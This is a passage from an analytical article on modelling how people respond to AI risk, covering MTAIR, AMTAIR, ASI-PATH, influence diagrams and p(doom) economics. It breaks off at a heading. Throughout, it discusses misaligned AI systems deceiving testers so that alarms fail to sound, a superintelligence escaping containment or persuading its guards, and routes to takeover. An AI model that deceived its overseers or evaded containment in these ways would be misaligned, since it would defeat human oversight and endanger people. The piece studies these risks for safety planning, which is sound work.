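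| Corrigible | Deceptive or influence-seeking | Progress | Chance that people catch and fix the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | 0.95 |
| No | No | Slow | 0.7 |
| No | No | Fast | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | Slow | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | Fast | 0.05 |

Three yes/no inputs have eight combinations, but the table needs only five numbers because the other two inputs make no difference once a system is corrigible. The research fellows who discussed Carlsmith's argument struggled to put one probability on high-impact failures because the premise covers such different scenarios. A table could make this easier by letting them estimate a probability for each scenario separately.

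However, each number combines the chance that someone notices the problem with the chance that they then do enough about it. The 0.3 could mean that people notice about 30% of the time and nearly always act, or that they nearly always notice but act about 30% of the time. Better tools for examining AI systems would help a lot in the first case. In the second, people would mostly ignore the evidence those tools produced.

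The running example keeps the two questions apart, so it can show where deception does its damage. Suppose that a misaligned system deceives its testers and sets off the alarm with probability only 0.05. The developer still holds with probability 0.9 after an alarm and 0.4 after silence. Then

h = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.425

and the risk is about 6.2%. This is higher than the 5.5% for a developer who ignores the alarm and holds half of all systems at random. Part of the difference arises because fewer alarms sound, so the developer holds back fewer systems overall. But the alarm has also become misleading. It sounds for 10% of harmless systems and only 5% of misaligned ones, so hearing it should lower the probability of misalignment, from 0.2 to about 0.11. A developer who doesn't realize this holds 45% of the harmless systems and 42.5% of the misaligned ones.

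If only half of misaligned systems are deceptive in this way, the risk is about 4.9%. To put this in a network, the modeller should make deception an input to the alarm but not to the response, because the developer can't see whether a system is deceptive and can respond only to the evidence available.

### Governments and other governing systems

The second human response is in the part of the map about decisive strategic advantage. The leading project could be a company team, a state laboratory, a military or a rogue group. It can gain such an advantage only if "governing systems" don't prevent it. These systems include governments, institutions, laws, norms and other AI systems, including rival HLMI projects.

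In MTAIR, HLMI can gain an advantage in three ways if the governing systems fail. Several HLMI systems could form a coalition, the first HLMI could pull ahead before it has competitors, or one of many could overtake the rest. Fast economic growth after HLMI makes a single winner more likely, because it tends to widen the leader's advantage and prompts rivals to give up or sell out.

The modellers are very unsure how big an advantage a project needs to take over. They point out that Hitler took control of Germany mostly by manipulating its politics, while holding far less than half of its wealth, and that Napoleon built his Grande Armée during his conquest of Europe, not before it. For an upper limit, they consider a project that grows to more than half of the world economy without seizing anything or attacking anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a project starts at 1% of world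 output and doubles in size every year while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. To match the other 99%, it must grow 99-fold, which takes about 6.6 years. In this part of the model, the project takes over if its lead over competitors is longer than that.

Officials seem unlikely to do nothing during those years. By the fourth year, the project would make up about a seventh of the world economy, and governments could tax it, break it up, nationalize it or cut off its electricity. The growth calculation determines how long they have to do so. Whether they would use that time falls under the governing-systems node, but the modellers describe only what counts as a governing system, not what would make one act.

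That omission matters because the members of the category work so differently. A legislature needs a majority, a norm among researchers works only if they care what their colleagues think, and a rival AI system might have its own aims. Suppose three governing systems each have an independent 30% chance of doing their part. If any one of them can stop the project, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three have to act, because a regulator must detect a violation, a court must rule on it and a ministry must enforce the ruling, the chance is 0.3³, or about 3%. A single probability for "governing systems" could reasonably be either figure.

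### Outcomes without a decision maker

Both nodes represent events rather than choices. One is whether people fix a problem, and the other is whether institutions block a project. Their inputs are mostly facts about the AI system and the pace of progress.

Suppose an engineer finds signs that a new model is deceiving its testers, but she cannot stop the release. Her chief executive can, but hears about the evidence third-hand, a week before a competitor's launch. A government agency might have the legal power to order a delay but know nothing about the model. Whether people correct course depends on how evidence moves between these three and on what each stands to lose by acting. MTAIR represents all of this with one probability, so it has no input that a user could change to estimate the effect of giving the agency access to test results.

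The map does include incentives elsewhere. One node represents the incentive to take humans out of the loop, which makes society more dependent on AI and therefore less able to shut it down. Another represents a possible "fire alarm", a recognized sign that HLMI is near, which speeds up safety research by bringing insight or money. Both are useful inputs to a model of human response, and the fire alarm is close to what this article calls a warning shot, but neither node specifies who responds. A modeller could add deadlines, reporting lines and other features of organizations as further inputs.

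Even with those inputs, a probability table only records how people tend to behave, which may change with their circumstances. In the running example, improving the alarm lowers the probability that a silent system is misaligned from 0.1 to about 0.03. A developer who understood this would have good reason to deploy silent systems more freely. If it held back silent systems with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, the better alarm would reduce the risk only to 2.6%, not 2.35%. The modeller has to anticipate that reaction and change the table by hand, because a chance node has no options or goals from which to calculate it.

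### What an arrow can't predict

The MTAIR project explains that an arrow in its model means that information about the first node affects the probability of the second, and that an arrow represents a cause only where doing so helps in estimating that probability.

One input to the node for influence-seeking behavior is reasoning by analogy from organisms, companies and states, which seek influence to varying degrees. Learning that most companies seek influence might reasonably make someone more worried about HLMI. But a law that made companies seek less influence would not make HLMI safer, because the arrow from this input represents evidence about what complex, goal-directed things tend to do.

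It's easy to spot that the analogy isn't a cause. The more dangerous arrows are ones that look causal and give accurate predictions. Suppose there are 100 developers, 50 cautious and 50 hasty. Of the cautious ones, 40 pay for outside audits, and of the hasty ones only 10 do. Cautious developers catch 80% of misbehavior and hasty ones catch 30%, and in this invented world the audits make no difference to either group. The audited developers catch

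(40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 50 = 0.70

of their problems, while the same calculation gives 0.40 for developers without audits. A network with an arrow from audits to catching misbehavior, and tables filled with these two numbers, would correctly predict that a developer with an audit is more likely to catch a problem.

If a regulator makes audits compulsory, the catch rate stays at 55%, the average across all 100 developers. The network wrongly predicts that it will rise to 70% everywhere, because being audited was a sign of a cautious company only while audits were voluntary.

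The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the effect of an intervention with a special operator, do(x), to distinguish making x happen from observing that it has happened. If z is the only thing that affects both x and the outcome y, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z)

where each sum runs over the possible values of z. The formulas differ only in the last term. When someone merely observes an audit, they should adjust their beliefs about how cautious the company is. When a law imposes the audit, they should keep the original proportions. To use the second formula, the modeller needs to know which variables are common causes, and so which way the causes run. A purely evidential arrow doesn't supply that information.

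This limits what MTAIR can be used for. Its builders wanted the model to help people choose between research programs and other ways of reducing risk, and such choices are interventions. A user would first have to work out which arrows on the path from an intervention to an outcome are causal.

The map's builders list further problems with the part about losing control. They think its logic is too binary. It also leaves out worlds with a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems, and the possibility that people recover from a temporary loss of control. Such a recovery is one of the main things a human response could achieve. If people lose control with probability 10% but regain it in time in half of those cases, the chance of a permanent loss is 5%. Without a node for recovery, the modeller must either count every loss as permanent or implicitly exclude recoverable losses from the definition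 of "losing control".

### From a map to numbers

In 2021 the MTAIR team was still building its qualitative model and described the quantitative one as largely in the planning stage. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post on getting judgments from experts, reports that the team had tried its methods internally but not on outside experts. In the first method, which involved no probabilities, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their reasons, so the team could learn whether different experts meant the same things by the same words. The team had not yet worked out how to summarize the results, and further steps depended on the feedback it received.

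The 2022 summary report describes an initial software version that accepts probability estimates. Some members built the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument in 2023, but no fully quantified version of the whole map seems to have followed. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory had funded the work for only one year, after which other members continued with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. In an undated profile, the governance researcher Sammy Martin describes himself as formerly of the MTAIR project, though he may just have left before the others.

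Building maps like this takes a lot of expert time, so Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to hand much of the work to language models. His thesis presents AMTAIR, a program that turns a written argument about AI risk into a Bayesian network. The thesis's background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, estimates that the MTAIR team spent 200 to 400 expert-hours formalizing one argument by hand. It also credits MTAIR with structured expert interviews and sensitivity analysis, which the project's own posts had described as plans.

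AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model lists the argument's claims and arranges them in a hierarchy, with the causes of each event indented beneath it. The notation, ArgDown, normally shows which claims support which others, but Meyer adapted it to show causes. A person can check this structure before the second stage, when the language model adds each variable's possible states and their probabilities in an extended notation that Meyer calls BayesDown. Ordinary software then turns the result into a network that users can explore and change.

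A short example in the background chapter shows why someone should check the numbers too. It gives existential catastrophe a probability of 5% and human disempowerment a probability of 20%. It also gives catastrophe a 95% chance if disempowerment occurs and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. But these last three figures imply that the probability of catastrophe is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. The example only illustrates the notation and isn't a finding about AI. Still, the error is a likely one for any system that copies every probability it finds in a text, since a node with parents needs only its conditional probabilities and an extra overall figure can contradict them. A program could easily check for this.

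Meyer's main demonstration is an extraction of Carlsmith's argument, which he says turned weeks of manual work into minutes of computation. He calls the validation preliminary. In an appendix called *The Validation Frontier*, he says validation is difficult partly because reasonable experts disagree about the basic structure of an argument, so there is no single correct network to compare with the program's output. He writes in the thesis's *Conclusion* that he compares extractions with experts' own annotations. In *Bucknall Case Study*, for instance, he uses a manual extraction of a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might contribute to existential risk.

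*Discussion*, the chapter on limitations, cites early results suggesting that formal models outperform intuition on complex risks, but it describes empirical validation as future work. Its section on adversarial testing mostly proposes future tests, such as feeding the program contradictory or circular arguments. AMTAIR has shown that software can produce a plausible network quickly, but it is still unclear whether the networks are accurate enough to rely on.

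AMTAIR's most important weakness in representing human response is that it can miss links a writer leaves unstated. The limitations chapter gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives favor capabilities over safety and make technical solutions insufficient alone. A human reader sees that the incentives threaten the technical solution, but AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives, with no arrow between them. Writers often discuss institutions this way, describing a commercial pressure in one paragraph and a safety measure in the next and trusting the reader to connect them.

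Even a program that extracted a model perfectly from a text would only reproduce what the writer believes. Carlsmith discusses decision makers' beliefs and incentives at length, so a good program might recover a deployment decision with several inputs, but it could not recover probabilities he never gave. Any that a language model filled in would be its own guesses about how people behave.

### How quickly the tables grow

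Adding inputs to the response node makes the model more realistic, but a yes/no response with n yes/no inputs needs 2ⁿ probabilities. For example, a developer's choice might depend on six inputs: whether an alarm has sounded, a competitor is about to release, a regulator is watching, investors are impatient, staff are objecting and another company has recently had an accident. The modeller then needs 64 probabilities, or 729 if each input has three levels.

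The rows of the node's probability table are also hard to estimate. One row gives the probability that the developer holds when the alarm is silent, a competitor is close, no regulator is watching, investors are patient, staff are objecting and another company has just had an accident. Nobody has observed enough companies in that position to estimate it.

One remedy is a formula known as noisy-OR, which fills in the whole table from a few numbers. It is a looser version of the OR gate in a fault tree. Any one input can produce the outcome, but none of them is certain to. Each input i that is present has its own probability pᵢ of persuading the developer to hold, and there is a background probability p₀ that the developer holds for some other reason. The developer deploys only if every one of these fails, so

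P(hold) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

where the product covers the inputs that are present. In the running example, the developer holds with probability 0.4 after silence, so p₀ is 0.4. To get 0.9 after an alarm, the alarm's own probability must be about 0.83, since 1 − 0.6 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9. Now add objections from staff, with a probability of 0.5.

| | No objections | Staff object |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.4 | 0.7 |
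| Alarm | 0.9 | 0.95 |

With two inputs, noisy-OR needs three numbers instead of the four in a full table, but with ten inputs it needs 11 instead of 1,024. The questions an expert must answer are also easier, because each is about the effect of one thing at a time.

The noisy-OR formula depends on two assumptions that often fail for organizations. First, every input has to push in the same direction. A competitor's imminent release makes holding less likely, so a modeller would have to treat its absence as a reason to hold. Second, the inputs have to work independently. Giving a safety team the authority to block releases might do nothing without an alarm and a great deal with one, but noisy-OR would give it some effect without an alarm and a smaller additional effect with one.

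Modellers can handle such interactions by splitting the node. Ten inputs might divide into five that affect whether convincing evidence reaches the decision maker and five that affect whether she is willing to act on it. The two intermediate nodes need 32 probabilities each and the final response needs 4, for a total of 68. Splitting the node also separates noticing from acting, which MTAIR's "catch and fix" node combined. But the split works only if the first group of inputs affects the response solely through the evidence she receives. If a regulator's presence both brings evidence to her attention and makes her more afraid to ignore it, the modeller has to add another arrow, which enlarges the table.

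### No agreed formalism

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe reached no consensus on a formalism. It was mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and only partly about loss of control. But the difficulties its participants raised apply at least as strongly to models of human response, for which data are even harder to find.

Some participants doubted that detailed models are worth building when the evidence is sparse. A more detailed network can capture dependencies that a simple one misses, but it needs more guesses, and its results may change widely when the guesses change. The guesses may also be correlated, as they probably are for Carlsmith's premises. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs. Most current models treat their parameters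 as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. Modeling the correlations explicitly isn't always better, since it can introduce new parameters that are even more uncertain.

The participants also worried about models that stay fixed while people adapt. A modeller can add a separate copy of the response node for each period, or replace the network with a simulation in which many actors react to one another, but either change adds still more parameters. It takes less work to keep the model simple and revise it when something important changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest triggers such as a much more capable AI system or evidence that a central assumption has failed. For a response node, one trigger could be a company publicly ignoring its own alarm.

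The closest thing to a consensus was that the field should expect to use several models. A model that shows whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be wrong for choosing between safety measures. Two models that give very different totals may still rank the measures in the same order, and a decision maker often needs only the ranking.

In the running example, the model with a fixed probability and the model with a response table lead to different funding choices. Suppose a funder can pay for either the better alarm or research that lowers the probability of misalignment from 20% to 15%. With the fixed probability of 0.5, the research cuts the risk from 5.5% to about 4.1% and the alarm doesn't cut it at all. With the response table, the research cuts the risk from 3.7% to about 2.8% and the alarm cuts it to 2.35%. The results differ because only the response table makes the developer more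 likely to hold a system after an alarm than after silence. Averaging the results would hide this, so the funder would do better to investigate whether the developer does respond to alarms, perhaps by looking at what it did the last few times its own tests found something worrying.

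## Human response as a decision the model's user controls

An estimate of how often developers hold back systems doesn't help a developer decide whether to release its own. For that reader, the modeller can represent the response as a decision node, put the developer's costs in a utility node, and calculate the response instead of supplying it as an input.

### Solving the running example

Suppose that the developer loses 1 unit of utility by holding, whether or not the system is misaligned, and L units if there is a catastrophe. The option with the highest expected utility is then the one with the lowest expected loss. The developer hears the alarm before choosing, so an information arc runs from the alarm to the decision.

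After an alarm, the probability of misalignment is 0.6. The expected costs are

deploy: 0.6 × 0.5 × L = 0.3L

hold: 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 × L = 1 + 0.03L

After an alarm, holding has a lower expected loss than deploying if 0.27L is more than 1, which means that L is above about 3.7. After silence, the probability of misalignment is only 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.05L from deploying and 1 + 0.005L from holding. Holding is then better only if L is above about 22.2. Between those two values, the best policy is to hold after an alarm and deploy after silence.

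With L at 10, the four possible policies compare as follows. The expected cost is the probability of holding plus ten times the risk.

| Policy | Systems held | Risk of catastrophe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Always hold | 100% | 1% | 1.10 |
| Hold only after an alarm | 20% | 4.6% | 0.66 |
| Hold only after silence | 80% | 6.4% | 1.44 |

Without an alarm system, the developer could only deploy everything or hold everything. It would deploy everything, with an expected loss of 1.00. The alarm lowers the expected loss to 0.66, so it is worth 0.34 to the developer. A perfect test for misalignment would be worth 0.70.

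If the detection rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk falls to 1.9% and the expected cost to 0.45. The same improvement made no difference in the fixed-probability model, and it cut the risk from 3.7% to 2.35% in the model with a response table. Its effect is largest in this model because the developer always acts on an alarm and never holds without one.

But the developer minimizes its expected cost, not the risk of catastrophe. The next table shows that risk for developers that assign different costs to a catastrophe.

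| L | No alarm | Original alarm | Better alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 15 | 1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |

Without an alarm, a developer with L at 15 would be too worried to deploy anything. With the original alarm, it deploys the systems that don't trigger the alarm, and the risk rises from 1% to 4.6%. With L at 30, the original alarm changes nothing, but the better alarm reassures the developer enough that it starts deploying when the alarm stays silent, and the risk nearly doubles. Both developers are better off by their own standards, but a funder who cared only about preventing catastrophe would do better not to give them the alarm. Solving the influence diagram produces these reactions automatically.

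Ten is also a very low value of L for a catastrophe that might kill everyone. This developer should hold whenever the probability of misalignment is above 1/(0.45L). If a catastrophe is a million times as bad as holding back one system, the threshold is about two in a million. No realistic test could bring the probability that low, so the developer would always hold and the alarm would never change its decision. A developer that does deploy must either be extraordinarily confident in its system or use a much smaller L, perhaps because it counts only its own losses.

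### ASI-PATH and measures chosen in advance

Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model also contains decision nodes, but they represent a different kind of choice. The model covers a scenario in which people build a self-improving "seed AI" that becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more intelligent than humans in every respect, and takes control.

The top of the model is a fault tree in which a catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is achievable from a seed AI, someone builds the seed AI, attempts to contain it fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. Five decision nodes influence events lower in the tree.

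| Measure | What it influences |
|---|---|
| Review boards for risky research | Each route to a seed AI, and whether anyone builds an ASI without containment |
| Encouraging safety research | The ways in which attempts to make AI goals safe can fail |
| Enhancing human abilities | Slow takeoffs, in which enhanced people might keep up with the AI |
| AI confinement (restrictions built into the AI system) | Whether an ASI escapes containment |
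| AI enforcement (AI systems restraining other AI systems) | Whether an ASI escapes containment |

Each measure has a separate arrow to each event because its effect may differ from one event to another. For example, a review board might easily find a large project that imitates parts of the brain but have little influence over AI that emerges from existing computer networks.

Barrett and Baum define decision variables as ones "determined by decisions informed by the model", so the decision maker is someone who uses ASI-PATH. But they say that governments, companies, universities, funders, civil society and AI researchers could all carry out the measures these variables represent, and no single user controls all five variables. A university can set up a review board but can't arrange for AI systems around the world to restrain one another, so AI enforcement should be a chance node in a version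 of the model built for that university.

Barrett and Baum describe arrows from decision nodes only to uncertain events, and they describe no information arcs leading back. Their decision nodes therefore represent measures that someone fixes in advance, not responses to evidence. In the running example, this restriction would leave the developer with only the first two policies and raise the lowest possible cost from 0.66 to 1.00.

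Responses to evidence still affect ASI-PATH, but through its arrows. Once a review board exists, stopping a dangerous project still requires its members to read about the project, recognize the danger and recommend stopping it, and the researchers or their funders to comply. Barrett and Baum warn that a board might misjudge a project, never hear of a secret one, or have no authority over research abroad. Anyone who assigns a number to the arrow from "review boards" to "seed AI is created" has to account for all of this in a single estimate.

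The model represents other people's choices as uncertain events. Developers might build an ASI without containment because they don't know how to contain it, don't think containment would work, or want the AI to take control. The AI might also trick or persuade the people guarding it. Barrett and Baum include only two containment measures that the rest of society might take, human enhancement and AI enforcement. Leaving out the others matters most in a slow takeoff, which by their definition gives people time to intervene. A modeller could add a decision to halt the AI's self-improvement, with an information arc from its rate of improvement so far.

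ASI-PATH treats each event as either happening or not, without assigning probabilities, and Barrett and Baum describe no utility node. They offer the model as a foundation for later quantitative work. Until someone adds probabilities and a utility node, the model can show where a review board might help but not whether the board would be worth its cost.

### Choosing and observing

An analyst who wants those numbers might look at what happened after past decisions. As in the audit example, this can mislead even when the records are perfect. Take the developer from the response table, who holds with probability 0.9 after an alarm and 0.4 after silence. Of the systems it holds, 28% are misaligned, compared with 12% of those it deploys. The records would therefore show catastrophes following

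0.28 × 0.05 = 1.4% of held systems

0.12 × 0.5 = 6% of deployed systems

and suggest that holding cuts the risk by a factor of about four. In fact it cuts the risk tenfold. The records understate the benefit because the developer tends to hold the systems that look dangerous.

The bias can reverse the result. Suppose holding is less effective, so that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe 30% of the time when the developer holds it. Then 8.4% of held systems and 6% of deployed ones cause a catastrophe, so holding looks harmful. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home because they are sicker to begin with.

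The analyst needs to know the effect of making the developer hold, or do(hold) in Pearl's notation. To calculate it on a diagram, the analyst deletes every arrow into the response node, fixes the response at "hold" and leaves the other probability tables unchanged.

The developer's own calculation avoids the problem because it compares holding and deploying given the same evidence. An outside analyst can do the same by comparing only systems that set off the alarm, of which 60% are misaligned whether the developer held or deployed them. This works only if the alarm is the only link between misalignment and the developer's choice. If engineers also passed on private doubts, the systems the developer held after an alarm would still be more dangerous than the ones it deployed.

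### Can decision makers predict their own choices?

The solution to the running example never used a probability that the developer would hold. Some philosophers think a person who is still deciding should not have such a probability. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* uses "strong thesis" for the claim that people facing a choice assign no probabilities to their options. Its main defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi.

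One of their arguments is that these probabilities would have no use. A chief executive compares how good she expects each option to be, and the probability that she will choose an option is irrelevant to that comparison. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, accepts that someone could coherently have such a probability but calls it a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Spohn's other argument concerns the common practice of measuring a probability by the odds at which someone would bet. Suppose the alarm has sounded and L is 10, so the chief executive expects a loss of 1.3 from holding and 3 from deploying. Someone offers her a bet that she will deploy. She can make sure she wins by deploying, so she should take the bet and deploy if her net winnings would exceed 1.7, the difference between the two losses. She would accept a bet that costs 100 and pays 102, and also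 one that costs 1 and pays 3. She would refuse one that costs 0.1 and pays 1.1, although its odds are much better than those of the other two. Her choices depend on the net gain and not on the odds, so no betting odds represent her probability of deploying.

Levi adds that if she prefers to hold, she should pay almost any price up to the full prize for a bet that she will hold. If that price measures her probability of holding, she is certain that she will hold. Deploying is then no longer a serious possibility for her, so she has nothing left to decide.

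In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek answers that betting odds are a poor measure of belief when the bet affects the outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He adds that a rational person may not yet have worked out which option is best, or may doubt that she will act rationally when the time comes. She also has evidence about her choice that onlookers lack, such as a slight inclination one way. Hájek takes this last point partly from the philosopher James Joyce.

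Even if the probability of a decision maker's own act is no use in making the decision, that may be a reason to leave it out of the calculation, not to forbid it. According to a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a 2019 blog post, "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but a decision theory can prevent it by calculating each act's expected utility without using the act's own probability. Influence diagrams work this way. They include the probability of catastrophe if the developer holds, but not the probability that it holds. Rabinowicz thinks that a decision maker's beliefs can have such gaps and still be consistent.

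A careless analyst can still assign the decision a probability by accident. In the running example, the risk is 10% if the developer always deploys and 1% if it always holds. Suppose the analyst ignores the alarm and adds a claim that one catastrophe in eleven will involve a system that the developer held. This claim implies that the developer holds with probability 0.5.

The strong thesis seems least plausible for organizations. Hájek notes that groups also deliberate, and that people often attribute beliefs to groups. Directors who discuss how likely their board is to vote for a delay don't seem irrational, even if the vote is the next item on the agenda. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of the dispute is about what words such as "prediction" and "belief" mean. The dispute makes little practical difference to a modeller, since both sides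 can solve the same influence diagram and get the same policy.

### When the reader is not the decision maker

Neither side objects to other people predicting the choice. Levi allows even the chief executive to assign a probability to her own choice, provided she isn't deliberating about it at the time.

Both the chief executive and outsiders such as regulators may read a risk report. The modeller can serve them all by giving the risk under each option and letting the outsiders supply their own probability of holding. A single total of 5.5% doesn't show the chief executive how much of the risk depends on her decision, which is what she most needs to know.

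The opposite mistake is to read the best policy as a forecast. With L at 10, the optimal developer has a 4.6% risk of catastrophe. The developer from the response table has a lower risk, 3.7%, because it also holds 40% of its silent systems. Its expected cost is higher, at 0.87 instead of 0.66. By its own standards this is a mistake, though one that makes everyone else safer. Other mistakes would raise the risk, so the risk under the best policy is neither a forecast of the actual risk nor a limit on it.

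### A planner who chooses for humanity

The decision maker in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is even further from any real person. It is a benevolent planner who decides for all humanity whether to develop transformative AI, defined as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive economic growth only if such AI also takes over the most important decisions, because human decision makers would be too slow. The planner must weigh that growth against the chance that the AI wipes out humanity.

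They begin with a probability tree. TAI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it isn't, there is still a probability p₄ that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. So

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, p(doom) is about 19%. But the planner chooses whether TAI arrives. Building it raises p₁ to 1 and the risk to 37.5%, while refusing reduces the risk to zero, so neither option carries a 19% risk.

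Growiec and Prettner don't try to predict p(doom). They ask how high it could be before the planner would refuse. In the simplest version, a misaligned TAI kills everyone at once and any other TAI brings lasting abundance. Write W₀ for total human welfare without TAI and W₁ for welfare with a safe TAI. The planner accepts a probability of extinction p if (1 − p)W₁ is greater than W₀, so the highest tolerable risk is

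p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mainly on relative risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If it is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people who are already well off have little to gain from becoming a thousand times richer. The table assumes that the economy grows by 30% a year with TAI and 1.75% without it, and that the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

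| Relative risk aversion | Highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which they consider realistic given estimates of how individuals behave. With that value, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Even with a value of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

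The 0.28% also depends on how rich people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That number is believable as dollars per year but far too high as a multiple of subsistence. If the starting level is 100 times subsistence and nothing else changes, the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 6%. This is over twenty times the published figure, though the planner would still reject TAI at the risk of 10% or more that many AI experts and executives have suggested.

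The planner also makes a single choice before seeing any evidence and can't build a weaker system first or wait for better tests. Adding those options could make the planner more willing to go ahead, because a plan to stop after a bad result is safer than a commitment to continue.

One objection is that no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner concede that a few political leaders and chief executives will probably make the real decision, that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks, and that competition may push them to go ahead anyway. They reply that they are asking what should be done, and that the planner's choice is a benchmark for measuring how far people's actual decisions fall short. They find that the planner would spend at least 10% of consumption a year even to remove quite small risks, whereas the world spends almost nothing on AI safety, and they conclude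 that underinvestment is "colossal".

The reply is right that a model can recommend a choice without predicting it, just as a doctor can say how much a patient should exercise without predicting that the patient will. But the benchmark depends heavily on its assumptions. Changing one parameter from 1 to 1.5 takes the planner from accepting a 45% risk to refusing a 1% risk. The benchmark also can't replace a human response node in a forecast, since the chance that TAI arrives depends on what the real decision makers do.

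### When people can't agree on the probabilities

Solving an influence diagram requires one probability for each uncertain event, but people may never agree on those probabilities for AI catastrophe, or even on the model's structure. ASI-PATH includes four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, and Barrett and Baum don't know whether any one of them would be enough or whether all four are necessary. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that the AI is unsafe is about 6% in the first case and 94% in the second.

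Robust decision making, which RAND Corporation researchers developed for long-term policy problems, is a method for such situations. The analyst tests several policies against many plausible futures and looks for one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than the best policy for one set of probabilities. The analyst then works out which conditions would make that policy fail and tries to improve it.

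In the running example, the developer might be unsure how common misalignment is and whether a misaligned system would deceive its testers. If it did, the alarm would detect the system only 5% of the time. The table gives the expected cost of three policies in four futures, with L = 10.

| Policy | 2% misaligned | 20% misaligned | 50% misaligned | 50% misaligned and deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
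| Always deploy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Always hold | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Hold only after an alarm | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1.50 | 2.46 |

One way to compare the policies is by regret, the difference between a policy's cost in a given future and the cost of the best policy for that future. Across the first three futures, holding only after an alarm has the smallest worst-case regret, at most 0.25, compared with 0.91 and 1.25 for the other two policies. In the fourth future, its regret rises to 1.21 because the developer deploys nearly every dangerous system. Across all four futures, always holding has the smallest worst-case regret.

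The ranking therefore depends on whether the analyst thought to include deception, and adding enough frightening futures could make almost any precaution look robust. Judging policies by their worst regret also gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one. It is often more useful to find the probability at which the better policy changes. Suppose the only two candidates are the original future, with 20% of systems misaligned, and the one with common, deceptive misalignment. Always holding is better than following the alarm if the second future has a probability above about 27%. A developer whose advisers' estimates of that probability range from 40% to 90% can decide to hold without settling their disagreement.

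## Human response as the choice of actors with their own aims

A regulator can't choose whether a company holds back a suspect system, but it can try to predict the choice from the company's goals. In the running example, this needs no new arithmetic. Anyone who believes that the lone developer loses 1 by holding and 10 in a catastrophe can solve the influence diagram and predict that the developer will hold after an alarm and deploy if there is no alarm.

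A developer's choice is harder to predict when there are several developers, because the best choice for each depends on what the others do. A company willing to wait a year if its competitors also waited may see no point in waiting alone.

### Diagrams with several decision makers

An ordinary influence diagram has one decision maker, so it contains no strategic interaction (*Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, 2025). Koller and Milch removed this limit in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001; journal version 2003) by assigning each decision node and utility node to an agent.

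In the main example, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She could poison the tree without Bob seeing her do it. He would see the tree getting sick, though, and could pay for a tree doctor. Alice would see whether the doctor came before she decided about the patio.

To work out whether the poison is worth using, Alice needs to know what Bob would do about a sick tree. Bob doesn't need to know Alice's policy, because he can see the state of the tree and its chance of surviving the winter doesn't depend on how it got sick. Koller and Milch say that Alice's decision "strategically relies" on Bob's, and they give a test that finds such dependencies from the diagram's arrows alone. If the dependencies don't form a loop, the analyst can solve the decisions one at a time, here starting with Bob's.

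The diagrams can also be much smaller than the equivalent game trees. Koller and Milch imagine landowners along a new road who each decide what to build after seeing only the plots just before theirs. If ten landowners each have one private yes/no fact and two options, the game tree has over a million paths. The diagram has ten chance nodes, ten decision nodes and the utility nodes, with at most three arrows into each decision node.

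The usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no actor could do better by changing only its own. Once every decision node has a policy, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, because a policy has the same form as a conditional probability table. The earlier response table was therefore already a policy, but it didn't include the goals that would explain it.

### Two developers and one alarm

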